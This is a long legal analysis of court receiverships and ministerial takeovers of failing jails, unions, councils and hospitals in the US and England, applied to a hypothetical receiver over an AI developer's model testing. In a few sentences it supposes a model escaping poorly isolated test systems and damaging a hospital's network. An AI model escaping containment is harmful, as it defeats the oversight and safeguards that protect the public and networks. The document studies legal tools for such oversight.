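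School districts provide a larger sample, although state officials usually take them over under statutes, without a court order. In *Evaluating Education Governance* (2022), Beth Schueler and Joshua Bleiberg studied 35 districts that states took over between 2011 and 2016. They found no improvement in test scores on average, but results varied a lot between districts. This gives reason to doubt that replacing the people in charge generally works, though raising test scores is a different goal from preventing deaths or obeying a court order.

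Narrow takeovers may be more likely to succeed. Besides California's, a receivership ran medical care at the District of Columbia's jail from 1995 to 2000. But the subject of a takeover may matter as much as its scope. Medicine has recognised standards and a supply of trained people to hire, whereas reducing violence in a jail means changing how hundreds of guards and detainees treat each other.

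### Money and voters

A receiver over a public body can rarely raise money unless the politicians who control the budget agree. In 2008 California's second receiver, Clark Kelso, wanted $8 billion for prison medical facilities and asked the court to hold the governor in contempt when the state did not provide it.

A similar dispute is under way in Arizona. Federal judges had twice held the state in contempt over prison health care and fined it millions of dollars, and in February 2026 Judge Roslyn Silver ordered a takeover. She wanted a receiver in place quickly, partly so that the receiver could join the state budget negotiations. The governor had asked for an extra $108 million for prison health care and vetoed the budget that the legislature passed without it, according to *Judge seeks receiver to oversee healthcare for Arizona inmates*.

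Arizona's Senate majority leader called Silver's decision "a federal usurpation of state government". Hinds County similarly argued that a receiver would be "utterly unaccountable" to voters and taxpayers.

The complaint has some merit, because voters can remove a sheriff but not a receiver. Reeves has also barred France and his team from making public statements, which makes it harder for residents to judge their work. But constitutional rights do not depend on what most voters want, and in these cases elected officials had years to comply before a judge replaced anyone. A receiver also answers to the judge, who can review the receiver's decisions.

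The objection is strongest on spending. Extra money for a jail has to come from taxpayers or other services, and voters elect a county board to choose between them. Voters have much less reason to care who decides whether guards check the cells every half-hour. The Fifth Circuit's limit on budget power is therefore reasonable, even though it leaves France without the power he probably needs most.

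### Getting control back

The PLRA was meant to keep court control short. After two years, either side can ask the judge to end an order, and can ask again a year after each refusal. The judge must then end the order unless the judge finds in writing that it is still necessary to correct a current violation, and that it remains narrow and minimally intrusive. An order can still last much longer, because the judge can renew those findings for as long as the violations continue.

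Some Supreme Court justices think lower courts apply these limits too loosely. In 2019 a judge ordered New Orleans to build a new jail facility for detainees with mental health needs, and four years later the sheriff asked the court to end the order. The lower courts refused, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented in *Hutson v. United States* (2025), arguing that the order was unlawful from the start because the PLRA explicitly does not authorise courts to order prison construction.

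Alito also objected that the lower courts had expected the sheriff to justify ending the order, even though Fifth Circuit precedent required the other side to justify keeping it. Appeals courts disagree on this point. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, puts the burden on whoever wants the order to end.

The dissent has no legal force, and it concerned a building order, not a receivership. But Justice Neil Gorsuch also wanted to hear the case, which makes three of the four votes needed to take it. If the Court eventually adopts Alito's view of the burden, the government would have to prove again that a prison receiver was needed each time a county or state properly asked to end the receivership. That would make a 20-year receivership like California's much harder to sustain.

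Judges have tried various ways of ending a takeover. Control of Boston's housing authority went to the mayor rather than back to the board whose failures had led to the receivership. Returning California's prisons one at a time lets the receiver keep control of the worst ones. Reeves expected his receivership to end when Hinds County opened a new jail, which he thought would be in June 2025. The county now plans to finish the jail in 2028.

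Even when an institution is ready to leave court control, there may be no agreement on who should own it. In 2022 a federal judge, Henry Wingate, put the water system of Jackson, Mississippi, under an outside manager. In 2026 the state legislature created a nine-member regional authority to run the system once court control ends. Jackson sued because its mayor would choose only three of the members outright.

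In June, Wingate let the appointments go ahead but barred the authority from running anything until he decides otherwise, as Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate calls newly created Metro Jackson Water Authority "an unexecuted contingency"* (2026) reports. If the legislature's plan goes through, the city could hold a minority of the votes on its own water system while remaining liable for an estimated $130 million to $150 million of the system's debts.

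## Why does Britain need a statute to take over a failing council or hospital?

English judges will not run a public body if Parliament has given the job to someone else, because they hold that only Parliament can transfer it. Ministers therefore take over failing councils and hospitals under statutes that expressly give them the power, and the courts keep them to the wording. In 2013 the courts ruled that the wording did not allow a health secretary to use the failure of one London hospital trust to cut services at its neighbour, as he had done.

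### The judges who would not run a railway

In the 1860s the London, Chatham and Dover Railway borrowed money under powers that Parliament had given it, then failed to pay the interest. Its lenders wanted a court to put a manager in charge of the line. (In English usage a receiver strictly only collects money, while a manager runs the business, so a court that wants both appoints a "receiver and manager".)

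In *Gardner v London Chatham and Dover Railway Co (No 1)* (1867), Lord Justice Cairns rejected the idea that a court could appoint a manager to run the railway. He reasoned that a manager is the court's officer, so a court that appoints one "in effect assumes the management into its own hands". But Parliament had given the powers and duties of running the railway to the company alone. The company could not sign them away to its lenders, and a court could not take them over without Parliament's authority. Cairns also thought that nobody would really be answerable if the court's manager ran the line badly.

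He added that the order would have been improper even if the company had asked for it. American federal courts have been more willing to appoint receivers with a company's consent and to put railways into receivership.

Parliament dealt with the lenders' problem later that year. The Railway Companies Act 1867 stopped many creditors from seizing a working railway's trains, but it gave judges the authority to take over the railway. A creditor with an unpaid judgment could now ask the Chancery court to appoint a receiver and, if necessary, a manager.

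*Gardner* protects any organisation that Parliament has chosen to carry out particular duties. The organisation need not be a government body, since shareholders owned the railway in that case.

More than a century later, the Court of Appeal applied the same rule to council tenants in London. A strike had cut off their heating and hot water, and Camden council refused to make repairs it owed them, according to the law publisher ICLR's *Parker v. Camden London Borough Council* (1985). The tenants asked for a receiver and manager, but the court refused because the Housing Act 1957 had given the council the management of council homes. Five years earlier, Massachusetts' highest court had let a judge take over all of Boston's public housing.

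### What section 37 allows

The result in *Parker* is consistent with section 37 of the Senior Courts Act 1981, even though that section lets the High Court appoint a receiver whenever this seems "just and convenient". Judges read section 37 alongside other statutes, and they do not think a general clause about receivers lets them rearrange duties that Parliament has assigned. The New Law Journal's *Receivership* (2013) reports that the judge in a 2013 case between two companies, BAT Industries and Windward Prospects, said section 37 did not confer an "unfettered power".

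Private landlords have had much less protection. In *Hart v. Emelkirk* (1983), the owner of two neglected blocks of flats in Battersea bought them in 1979 but never registered its title or exercised its rights. Mr Justice Goulding knew of no precedent for the tenants' request, but he appointed a surveyor to collect the rents and manage the blocks, according to the Estates Gazette.

*Daiches v. Bluelake* (1985) went a little further. The landlord of Elm Park Mansions in Chelsea was still doing part of its job, but the court replaced it because the building needed urgent work that was unlikely to happen otherwise, as the Estates Gazette reports.

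These landlords owed their duties under leases, so *Gardner* did not help them. The cases would still be of limited use against an AI company, because the Court of Appeal later explained *Hart* as a way of preserving property. American fraud receiverships are an awkward precedent for supervising experiments for the same reason.

If Camden had defied court orders for years, as the American jails and housing authorities had, the judges might have been more sympathetic to the tenants. But Cairns's objection would still have applied, because it depended on who held the duties, however badly they performed them.

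English judges have other ways to enforce an order. The Camden tenants also asked for a mandatory injunction, which avoids the *Gardner* problem because it requires the council to do its own job. A procedural rule at issue in the case let a judge have someone else carry out a disobeyed order at the disobedient party's expense, much like Rule 70 in American federal courts.

### How ministers send commissioners into a council

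A minister can appoint outsiders, called commissioners, to exercise some of an English council's functions in its place. Every council has a "Best Value Duty" to arrange for continuous improvement in how it works, taking account of economy, efficiency and effectiveness. Under the *Local Government Act 1999, Section 15* (1999), the Secretary of State can intervene once "satisfied" that a council is failing to comply with this duty.

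This test is much easier to meet than the ones American judges apply. The minister does not have to show that the council has broken a court order or that milder measures have failed. If the council sued, a judge would ask whether the minister had acted lawfully and reasonably, and would not decide afresh whether the council was failing.

Ministers usually take smaller steps before they intervene. Draft guidance from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) describes a private warning letter, followed if necessary by a public notice. If there is still too little evidence, the minister can order an inspection under section 10 of the same act. The inspector can enter the council's premises and see its documents, and the council pays the inspector's fees. An inspection is optional, and MHCLG's *The Best Value Duty* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor's report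 was enough evidence.

The minister then normally announces that they are "minded to" intervene, and the council generally gets 10 working days to respond. Section 15 requires the minister to give the council a chance to respond unless the matter is urgent. If it is urgent, the minister must tell the council why it did not get that chance.

The minister can order the council to take certain steps, with or without an outsider to help. More drastically, section 15(6) lets the minister direct that "a specified function" pass to the minister or to a commissioner the minister nominates. The council must then follow that person's instructions and provide any help they need. Under a later amendment, other laws mentioning the council apply to the commissioner instead, where appropriate. This deals with the objection in *Gardner* because Parliament itself has moved the duties.

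If the council refuses to cooperate, the minister can ask a court to enforce the direction. The judge is then enforcing a takeover the minister has already ordered, whereas the American judges in Mississippi and New York had to design the takeovers themselves.

The act sets no maximum length for a direction. The minister can state a fixed period or keep the direction in force for as long as the minister considers appropriate.

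### Spelthorne

Intervention can move quickly, as it did in Spelthorne, a borough council in Surrey. After an inspection, a ministry official sent the council a proposed package of measures on March 17, 2025 and invited its response, citing the duty to do so in section 15 (Blythe, 2025, *JB Letter to SBC CEX Daniel Mouawad 17.3.25*). The council had until March 28 to respond, according to MHCLG's *Best Value Inspection Spelthorne Borough Council*, and the minister intervened on May 8. By comparison, the takeover of the Hinds County jail took more than three years to begin.

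MHCLG's *Spelthorne Final Directions* have two lists attached, one of actions for the council to take and one of functions that the commissioners exercise instead of the council. Any commissioner can act alone. The directions run until May 31, 2030, according to MHCLG's *Spelthorne final Explanatory Memorandum* (2025).

The takeover is limited. Spelthorne Borough Council's *Best Value Intervention* tells residents that the council still makes most decisions, and its elected leaders have stayed in office.

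The first commissioners had also inspected the council. MHCLG's *Spelthorne Letter to CEX* presents this as an advantage because they already knew the council's problems, and it probably did save time. But an inspector who may be appointed to fix a failure has some reason to find one, so a minister setting up a similar system for AI developers should probably keep the two roles separate.

In their first report, the Spelthorne Commissioners (2025) found a council with more than £700 million of debt, even after some restructuring, and serious weaknesses in its leadership, culture and finances. Their findings matched those of the inspection, but the same people wrote both, so the match is less reassuring. The council had made some progress by then, including a recovery plan and a new policy on setting money aside to repay debt, McGovern (2026) told Parliament in *Local Government Best Value*.

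As of December 2026, Spelthorne is still under commissioners. It will cease to exist on April 1, 2027, when it merges with five other boroughs and the western half of the county council to form West Surrey Council. In July 2026 ministers put a single team of commissioners over Spelthorne and Woking, another of the merging councils, which has debts in the billions. According to the Woking News and Mail's *Commissioners to assess debt risks for new West Surrey council*, the team will advise the new council and challenge its decisions, but at this stage it will have no executive powers there. The commissioners' power to take decisions does not automatically carry over to the new council, even though the debts may.

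Bedford may be the next council to have commissioners appointed. Ministers ordered an inspection there in February 2026, and on October 15 the Communities Secretary, Angela Rayner, said she was minded to appoint them. Peters (2026) reports in *Rayner expected to send in commissioners to Bedford BC* that the intervention could last three years.

### The hospital next to the failing one

Most hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) belong to trusts, which are separate legal bodies. In 2012 the government took control of South London Healthcare NHS Trust, which ran three hospitals and could not balance its books. This was the first use of a regime that Parliament had created in 2009, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Council joy as Health Secretary loses appeal over hospital services shake-up*.

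Under that regime, the Secretary of State for Health can appoint a "trust special administrator" if the minister considers it appropriate in the interests of the health service. The appointment suspends the trust's chairman and directors, and the administrator takes over their functions. The administrator must also recommend what the minister should do "in relation to the trust". The administrator has 45 working days to write a draft report, 30 to consult on it and 15 more to produce the final version.

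The administrator in South London, Matthew Kershaw, published his final report on January 8, 2013. His proposals for the trust's own hospitals would have improved its finances a good deal but not enough, and they fell short of new recommendations on emergency and maternity care. He therefore looked at the whole of south-east London and recommended cutting services at University Hospital Lewisham, which belonged to a different trust.

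Lewisham's mayor, Steve Bullock, called the hospital well managed and solvent, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Council wins High Court battle over cuts to services at local hospital*. On January 31, Health Secretary Jeremy Hunt still approved a modified version of the plan that would have downgraded the hospital's emergency and maternity units.

Lewisham council and a local campaign group sued. In July, Silber (2013) ruled in *R (Lewisham Council and another) v SS for Health and the TSA* that Kershaw and Hunt had exceeded their powers. The government appealed, and the appeal depended entirely on the meaning of the phrase "in relation to the trust".

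The government's case was quite reasonable. Hospitals depend on each other, so a change at one affects the rest, and sometimes changes within a failing trust are not enough to rescue it. The government's lawyers argued that "in relation to" is a broad phrase and that Parliament had designed the regime for exceptional problems. They warned in writing that a narrow reading would probably make the regime a "dead letter". At the hearing, however, their barrister dropped that warning and suggested that the "vast majority" of cases might not need action outside the failing trust.

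The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in *Trust Special Administrator Appointed to South London Healthcare NHS Trust v. London Borough of Lewisham* (2013). An administrator takes over the role of one trust's directors and has no authority over any other trust, so action in relation to Trust A could not include action at Trust B, even if the plan for Trust A depended on it.

Their point about consultation is probably the most persuasive. NHS law normally requires a long public process before a hospital loses services. The special regime replaced it with a short one and did not require the administrator to consult other trusts. Parliament is very unlikely to have let an administrator recommend closing another trust's maternity unit without having to consult that trust. Kershaw had consulted more widely than the act required, but the judges said this could not change what the act meant.

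The government also had trouble defining the limits of the power it claimed. Its barrister accepted that an administrator could have recommended changes outside south-east London if the plan for the failing trust required them. The judges replied that if Parliament wanted a power that wide, it had to say so expressly.

The ruling cancelled the report and Hunt's decision only to the extent that they affected Lewisham. Lock, the campaign's barrister, makes the same distinction in *David Lock on the landmark case concerning the future of Lewisham Hospital* (2013).

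Ministers had already added a clause to a bill before Parliament, under which action in relation to one trust could include action at another. This did not help them in court, where the judges remarked that they would have expected this kind of wording in the original act if the government's reading had been right. Public Finance's *Hunt 'acted unlawfully' on Lewisham, appeal court rules* reports that the trade union Unite wanted Hunt to abandon the change, but Parliament passed it in the Care Act 2014. An administrator can now recommend action at another trust if it is necessary for, and consequential on, action at the failing one.

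### Where the boundary would fall at an AI company

The Lewisham judges were interpreting one phrase in one act, and no American court has to follow them. But their reasoning fits companies fairly well, because each company in a group is also a separate legal entity. A power over one entity doesn't cover another unless the law extends it.

Suppose a statute let the government put a manager in charge of testing "in relation to" the developer in the running example, and the test machines were in a cloud supplier's data centre. The manager could do anything the developer's contract with the supplier allowed, such as switching off the rented machines, changing their network settings or ending the contract. But even if a weakness in the supplier's own network had let a model escape, the manager could not order the supplier to rebuild it.

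If the manager's powers include voting the developer's shares in a subsidiary, the manager might be able to use those votes to replace the subsidiary's directors. The manager could not control a parent or sister company this way, because the developer has no such rights over them. Nor could the manager run an outside laboratory that tests models for the developer, though they could stop sending it models.

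The manager's decisions can still affect others. If a failing hospital closes a ward, neighbouring hospitals get more patients, and if a developer cancels a contract, its supplier loses money. The Lewisham ruling prevents an administrator from recommending what a neighbouring hospital should do.

A developer could try to exploit the boundary by moving its testing staff and computers into a new affiliate. The manager would then be in charge of an empty department, much as Spelthorne's commissioners will have no council to run after April 2027. An American judge could partly address this, because an injunction also binds people who know about it and help a party break it. An affiliate or supplier that did so could be in contempt, but the injunction would not put a receiver in charge of it.

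The government would do better to deal with affiliates when it first seeks the order. It could name each company that takes part in testing, show why the order needs to cover that company, as the Fifth Circuit required in the Barton fraud case, and ask that the order still cover the testing work if the developer moves it. Affiliates and suppliers should also get notice and a chance to object, because the lack of any duty to consult Lewisham's trust counted heavily against the government.

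A narrow boundary can keep the manager from fixing a failure whose cause lies outside it. Kershaw concluded that he could not fix his trust's finances from within, and the receiver at the Mississippi jail cannot make prosecutors bring cases to court faster. The problem is probably smaller for isolated test systems, at least if the developer owns its machines. If it rents nearly all of them, the manager may depend on suppliers who have no duty beyond their contracts.

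## Do the public-body precedents apply to a private AI company?

The public-body precedents apply only in part. They give the government good support once a developer has disobeyed a court order, because the judges in those cases were also trying to enforce their own orders. But a receiver is harder to justify for an AI company, because the company has owners with property rights and can usually stop the dangerous activity altogether, whereas a county cannot easily stop running its jail. In one respect a receiver is easier to justify for a company, since taking control of it does not displace elected officials.

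Courts have also put private organisations under outside control to stop ongoing wrongdoing. The best examples are labour unions that the Mafia controlled. These unions resemble an AI company more than a jail does, but not very closely.

### Breaking a statute rather than the Constitution

Most of the public bodies in the American cases were violating constitutional rights. Federal judges have to protect those rights even if legislators would rather spend the money elsewhere, so they had good reason to order stronger remedies when milder ones failed. A developer with badly isolated test systems has more likely broken a statute or created a public nuisance. Legislators can decide how strongly to enforce a statute, and if they chose fines, the company could fairly argue that a judge should not impose a remedy taken from cases about prisoners dying of neglect.

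But judges have also taken control of organizations for lesser violations. The takeover of Boston's public housing began with breaches of a sanitary code, and the court in the sheet metal workers' case appointed an administrator to enforce a civil rights statute.

A federal court has supervised another New York union, Local 580 of the ironworkers, under the same statute since 1978. When the union repeatedly disobeyed, the court issued contempt orders and imposed more duties on it. In February 2026, 55 years after the government first sued the union, an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to approve a settlement that would have ended the supervision (Duane Morris, *Settlement Stalled Yet Again*, 2026).

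Once a company is in contempt, the source of its original duty matters less, but the seriousness of the harm still matters. Patients in California's prisons were already dying needlessly when a judge decided to appoint a receiver, whereas the developer in the running example may have created only a risk. The government's case would be much stronger if the developer's model had already escaped and damaged a hospital's network.

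### Why not just switch it off?

Judges preferred appointing a receiver to closing the Hinds County jail or South Boston High School. After a closure, the county would still have had to hold its detainees somewhere, and the city would still have had to teach its children.

An AI developer has no comparable duty to keep testing a new model. A judge could order it to stop all tests of unreleased models until it had isolated the systems. That order would be easy to define and fairly easy to check. Anthropic's response to the June 2026 export controls showed that a developer can switch off even models that customers are using.

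The company's best argument is probably that a halt would be milder than a receivership, because judges ask whether a milder measure would work before they appoint a receiver. The government could reply that a halt is not always milder. A complete stop could harm a company trying to finish its next model far more than an outsider controlling its network connections would, and it could also interrupt useful safety research. The Supreme Court had a similar worry about immediately banning the tobacco trust from trading. A halt would also still depend on managers who had already disobeyed twice, unless the judge sent a contractor to disconnect the machines.

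A sensible order might combine the two remedies by halting the tests and letting each system restart once a receiver had confirmed that it was isolated. The company could then accept the receiver or leave the machines off. Forcing a receiver on a company that had willingly stopped testing would be very hard to defend.

### Voters and owners

Federal judges hesitate to run public bodies partly because voters are supposed to control those bodies. When Judge William Orrick ended 23 years of court oversight of the police in Oakland, California, in September 2026, he said that oversight should come from the people, according to KTVU's *Judge ends federal oversight over Oakland PD after 23 years* (2026). If the defendant is a state or county, the judge also has to consider federal interference in its government. Neither concern protects an AI developer, whose directors answer to shareholders. The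 Prison Litigation Reform Act's limits on court orders don't apply either, because they cover only prisons and jails.

Money should be less of a problem at a private AI developer than at a public body. The Fifth Circuit left the Hinds County jail's budget to elected supervisors, but elected officials don't control a private developer's budget, so a judge would not have that reason to keep a receiver away from the testing budget. A rich developer can also afford new network controls. The receiver would need a spending limit, but only to protect the shareholders.

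An AI company has no voters, which could make the receivership harder to end. Judge Orrick could leave oversight of Oakland's police to a commission of citizen volunteers, but a judge ending an AI company's receivership would normally have to return testing to the board that had failed at it, perhaps with a new head of safety.

A private company can object that a receivership takes its shareholders' property and restricts its speech. Many of those shareholders will have had nothing to do with the company's violation. A county has no shareholders, and it has little claim to free speech against the state that created it. A receiver also cannot stop a company's researchers from resigning and joining a competitor.

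### What courts have done to private organisations

| Organisation | How outside control began | What the outsiders could do | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teamsters Local 560, New Jersey | A judge ordered it after a trial | Replace the whole executive board | 1986–1999 | Mafia influence removed, but slowly |
| The Teamsters' national union | The union settled just before trial | Investigate and punish corruption, and supervise elections | 1989–2026 | More than 500 people suspended or expelled |
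| Apple | A judge ordered it after a trial | Review antitrust policies and training | 2013–2015 | Long disputes over access and fees |

### Local 560

In 1982 Local 560 of the Teamsters had about 10,000 members working for some 425 companies in New Jersey and New York. Anthony Provenzano, a member of the Genovese crime family, and his associates had dominated the local for decades. They took payoffs from employers and frightened members out of opposing them, and in 1961 Provenzano had a popular rival murdered.

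The Justice Department sued in March 1982 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law against controlling or running an organisation through a pattern of serious crimes. In March 1984, after 51 days of testimony, Judge Harold Ackerman ordered what amounted to a full receivership, replacing the union's executive board with a trustee until the members could hold free elections.

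RICO does not mention trustees, but it lets judges prevent further violations through "appropriate orders, including, but not limited to" orders that make people give up their interest in an organisation or restrict their future activities. As the court quoted it in *U.S. v. Local 30*, a later case about a roofers' union, the clause also mentions dissolving or reorganising an organisation.

The ousted officers argued that Ackerman had no power to remove them. The Third Circuit upheld the trusteeship in December 1985, in an opinion by Judge Leonard Garth (*United States of America v. Local 560*, 1986). Garth relied on a House committee report that described the list of remedies as incomplete. He also reasoned that a judge who could bar people from returning to office must be able to remove them.

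The government could use Garth's reasoning with any statute that has an open-ended remedies clause, but RICO's is unusually broad. Congress told courts to read RICO liberally and said expressly that the listed remedies were only examples. The phrase "other order requiring compliance" in the FRONTIER Act gives much weaker support. The Supreme Court has also become stricter about remedies since 1985. Careless testing at an AI company is also not racketeering, whereas Local 560's officers had helped gangsters extort the union's own members.

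The aftermath shows the risk of delay. Ackerman suspended his own order while the union appealed, so the trustee did not take over until June 1986. According to Debevoise (1988) in *United States v. Local 560 (I.B.T.)*, the old board stayed in office in the meantime, and Michael Sciarra, who had testified that Provenzano was his idol, became president. The government later told the court that Provenzano's group had kept its influence well into the trusteeship.

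Ackerman replaced the first trustee in 1987, and the trusteeship was then due to end that December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Union Dominated by Provenzano*. A year later the members finally had a contested election, and allies of the ousted leaders won by nearly two to one (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). The new trustee stayed until 1999. By then he and law enforcement officials were satisfied that the Mafia had gone, and a former truck driver had beaten a ticket led by Sciarra's nephew (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Teamsters Local Declared Mob-Free*, 1999).

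A wait of more than two years would be much worse at an AI developer, which might build several new models in that time. A judge who suspended a receivership during an appeal should at least keep the unsafe test systems switched off.

### The Teamsters decree

In June 1988 the Justice Department sued the leaders of the whole Teamsters union and 26 reputed mobsters under RICO. Before it sued, 264 members of Congress had signed a petition against the idea, according to *Breaking the Devil's Pact*, Jacobs and Cooperman's history of the case.

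The government wanted Judge David Edelstein to appoint a court officer immediately, with power over spending, appointments and discipline. He refused because important factual and legal questions had to be resolved at trial. A government asking for a receiver for an AI company on the first day of a case could expect a similar refusal. The union settled in March 1989, just before trial.

*Combating Organized Crime with Union Democracy* (Jacobs and Portnoi, 2009) describes how the consent decree divided the work among three court-appointed officers. An investigations officer brought disciplinary charges, an independent administrator decided them, and an election officer supervised a new system in which members voted directly for their national leaders. A three-person review board took over most of the disciplinary work after the 1991 election. The union's leaders still bargained with employers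 and managed its ordinary business.

The Teamsters decree is probably the closest private example of a targeted receivership. It gave outsiders authority over discipline and elections, where the union had failed, but not over the rest of the union. A court overseeing an AI developer could divide the work in a similar way, with one person inspecting the test systems and another deciding whether a test may proceed. This would cost more than a single receiver, but the person who finds a fault would not also rule on it.

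The decree is weaker as legal precedent because the union agreed to it. The union did so under heavy pressure and soon fought the officers in court, but Edelstein never had to decide whether he could impose the same arrangement after a trial. The decree is therefore better evidence that such a system can work than that a judge can order it.

Court supervision of the Teamsters worked fairly well but took a very long time. Jacobs and Portnoi counted more than 500 members and officers suspended or expelled, and thought that by 2009 the Mafia's influence had mostly gone. The union's elections had a more mixed record. Ron Carey, a reformer, won the first one in 1991. His campaign diverted union money to his 1996 re-election, so the court's officers cancelled the result and later expelled him. In 2026 only the sitting president, Sean O'Brien, got the 5% of convention votes needed to stand, so he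 won without a members' vote.

Judge Loretta Preska ended federal oversight of the Teamsters in September 2026 at the joint request of the union and the Trump administration (Villani (2026), *Teamsters Set To Shed Federal Monitors After Judge's OK*). The oversight was costing members $4.5 million a year and had produced only three cases in two years, all minor, according to Gruenberg (2026), *After 37 years, federal oversight of Teamsters ends*. According to the union, Preska said the court had no intention of being an "indefinite monitor" (Deniz (2026), *U.S. District Court Grants End to 37-Year Federal Monitorship of Teamsters Union*).

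The evidence supports Preska's decision, but politics may have affected its timing. Joe Henry, a longtime reformer in the union, praised the ruling but told Gruenberg that it came when it did because O'Brien was close to President Trump. A rich AI company might also find a friendlier administration a few years into a receivership. The judge would not have to accept what the company and the government then proposed, as the ironworkers' union discovered in its own case.

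### Apple's unwelcome monitor

In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. She ordered the company to improve its antitrust policies and training, and appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer, to review them. Bromwich had no management powers, but he and Apple soon came into conflict.

According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015), Cote ordered Bromwich to assess the policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment. He asked to interview Apple's directors within six days. When Apple's outside lawyers objected, he wrote directly to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and the board. He proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including an administrative fee, and billed $138,432 for about two weeks. Cote had left the terms of his pay to the government, which had also nominated him.

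Bromwich's earlier monitoring jobs had all come from settlements, and the judges thought he had expected Apple to be as welcoming as the parties that had settled. A receiver appointed over an AI company after a contested contempt proceeding should expect much less cooperation than a monitor appointed under a settlement.

Apple asked the Second Circuit to remove Bromwich. The court refused, but several of its comments would help an AI company. An earlier panel had read the order narrowly, with the government's agreement. Bromwich could assess Apple's compliance programme and how the company explained it to staff, but could not investigate whether staff were obeying the law. He could demand only documents and interviews relevant to that assessment. He also had to follow the ethics code for federal judges and respect Apple's right to have lawyers present.

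The judges were especially worried about Bromwich's closeness to the government. He had given the government a statement to file against Apple. The judges called this "certainly remarkable" for an arm of the court. They described the fee arrangement as "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances."

A court may still be able to let an outsider investigate violations. The narrow reading applied to one order, and the Second Circuit did not decide whether that order was lawful. A receiver who could only read policies could not tell whether a test machine was connected to the internet. The order for an AI developer would have to give the receiver access to network records and specify whom the receiver could interview, because a court might read any gap in the company's favour.

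Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the result but also faulted Apple, saying it had mostly ignored a procedure for resolving disputes and let its complaints pile up. Bromwich delivered his fourth report in October 2015 (Cote, 2015, *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al*), and the monitorship ended after two years.

### Hearings before and after the takeover

The Constitution prevents the government from depriving anyone of property without due process, which normally means notice and a fair hearing first. An AI company would argue that a receiver could delay a product or see its most valuable research before anyone corrected a mistake.

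In the running example, the company has already had a hearing on the injunction and would have another on contempt. The judge should still hear evidence about the receiver separately, because proof that the company disobeyed does not show that an outsider could run its tests better.

How much evidence the government needs depends on the kind of case. In civil cases, a claim usually only has to be more likely true than not. The officers of Local 560 wanted a stricter standard, but Judge Garth rejected this, partly because the trusteeship was meant to reform the union, not to punish anyone. Civil contempt requires stronger evidence, so an AI company in a contempt case would have more protection than the union did.

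Appointing a receiver before a hearing, even in an emergency, is harder to justify. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court allowed a federal official to put a conservator in charge of a California savings and loan association before any hearing. The Court called the procedure drastic, but thought that a bank's credit might not survive a public investigation and noted that regulators had long acted this way. AI regulators have no such custom. Even if a model were escaping, the judge could stop the tests immediately and hold a hearing on the receiver a few days later.

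The company also needs a way to challenge the receiver's decisions. Apple had to take any complaint about its monitor to the government within ten days, and could go to Cote if the two sides couldn't settle it. That is too slow for an AI company whose receiver stops a test the day before a release. The judge could promise to hear urgent disputes within a day or two and require the receiver to give written reasons for every refusal. Federal law also allows an immediate appeal against an order appointing a receiver.

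### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. This can apply even if the government later returns the property. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken a coal mine by controlling it for about five months during the Second World War, while the mine's own officials kept running it as government agents. The government had to cover $2,241.26 of the company's losses.

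The government would prefer to rely on cases about seized banks. In *California Housing Securities v. United States* (1992) and *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected claims by the owners of a savings association and a bank seized by regulators. It reasoned that the owners had chosen to enter a heavily regulated industry knowing a takeover was possible. They therefore had no right to keep regulators out, so the takeover could not have taken that right from them.

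The bank cases are less useful to the government than they appear, because banks have faced official takeovers for generations under statutes that authorize them. An AI developer could point out that its owners had no similar warning in any AI law when they invested.

The government's better answer to a takings claim is that nobody has a property right to run dangerous tests in defiance of a court order. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) allows the government to stop what was already an unlawful nuisance without paying compensation. A receiver would also be enforcing a judgment against a lawbreaker, unlike the officials in *Pewee*, who took over a mine to secure coal for the war. The company would keep its equipment and its profits. The argument weakens if the receiver blocks lawful work unrelated to the violation or stays long after the company has complied.

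Even a good takings claim would probably not stop the receivership. The usual remedy is compensation, and in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) the Supreme Court said that courts generally should not block government action if the owner can sue for payment later. Courts have also not settled whether a judge's order can be a taking.

The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so a receiver who gave a developer's model or training methods to a regulator could expose the government to a much larger claim than one who delayed a few tests. The order should ban such disclosures unless the judge approves them first.

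### Could a receiver decide what a model may say?

An order to isolate test machines should survive a free speech challenge because it limits where a model can connect, regardless of what the model writes. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that was being used for prostitution, because the reason for closing it had nothing to do with the books. The Teamsters' leaders also invoked the First Amendment, arguing that the government's suit violated members' freedom of association. Judge Edelstein replied that the amendment protects only lawful association.

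The company's objection would be much stronger if the receiver could block a release because of what the model might say. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech before anyone has heard it. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut a newspaper under a public nuisance law. California's suit against OpenAI also relies on public nuisance, so the company would cite *Near* if the state asked for control over a model's answers.

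Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as anyone's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, was not prepared to say that they did. But developers choose how their models behave, and users have some right to receive information, so a government lawyer should not assume the First Amendment does not apply.

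The government's best reply is that it can regulate what software does even if the software is also speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The same reasoning could support limits on a model's ability to break into computers, but not a rule about which political opinions the model may express.

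A receiver appointed to oversee testing should have no authority over the viewpoints in the model's output. An order delaying a release until a specified security test is complete is easier to defend than one giving the receiver a general power to decide whether the model is good for the public. If the two sides disagree about whether a safety restriction is really a restriction on content, the judge should decide before the receiver enforces it.

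A developer could also argue that the government sought a receiver to punish it for its views. Judge Lin's finding that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech makes this a serious risk. The government would need to show that it acted because the developer disobeyed, and its case would be stronger if it had treated other developers with similar failures the same way.

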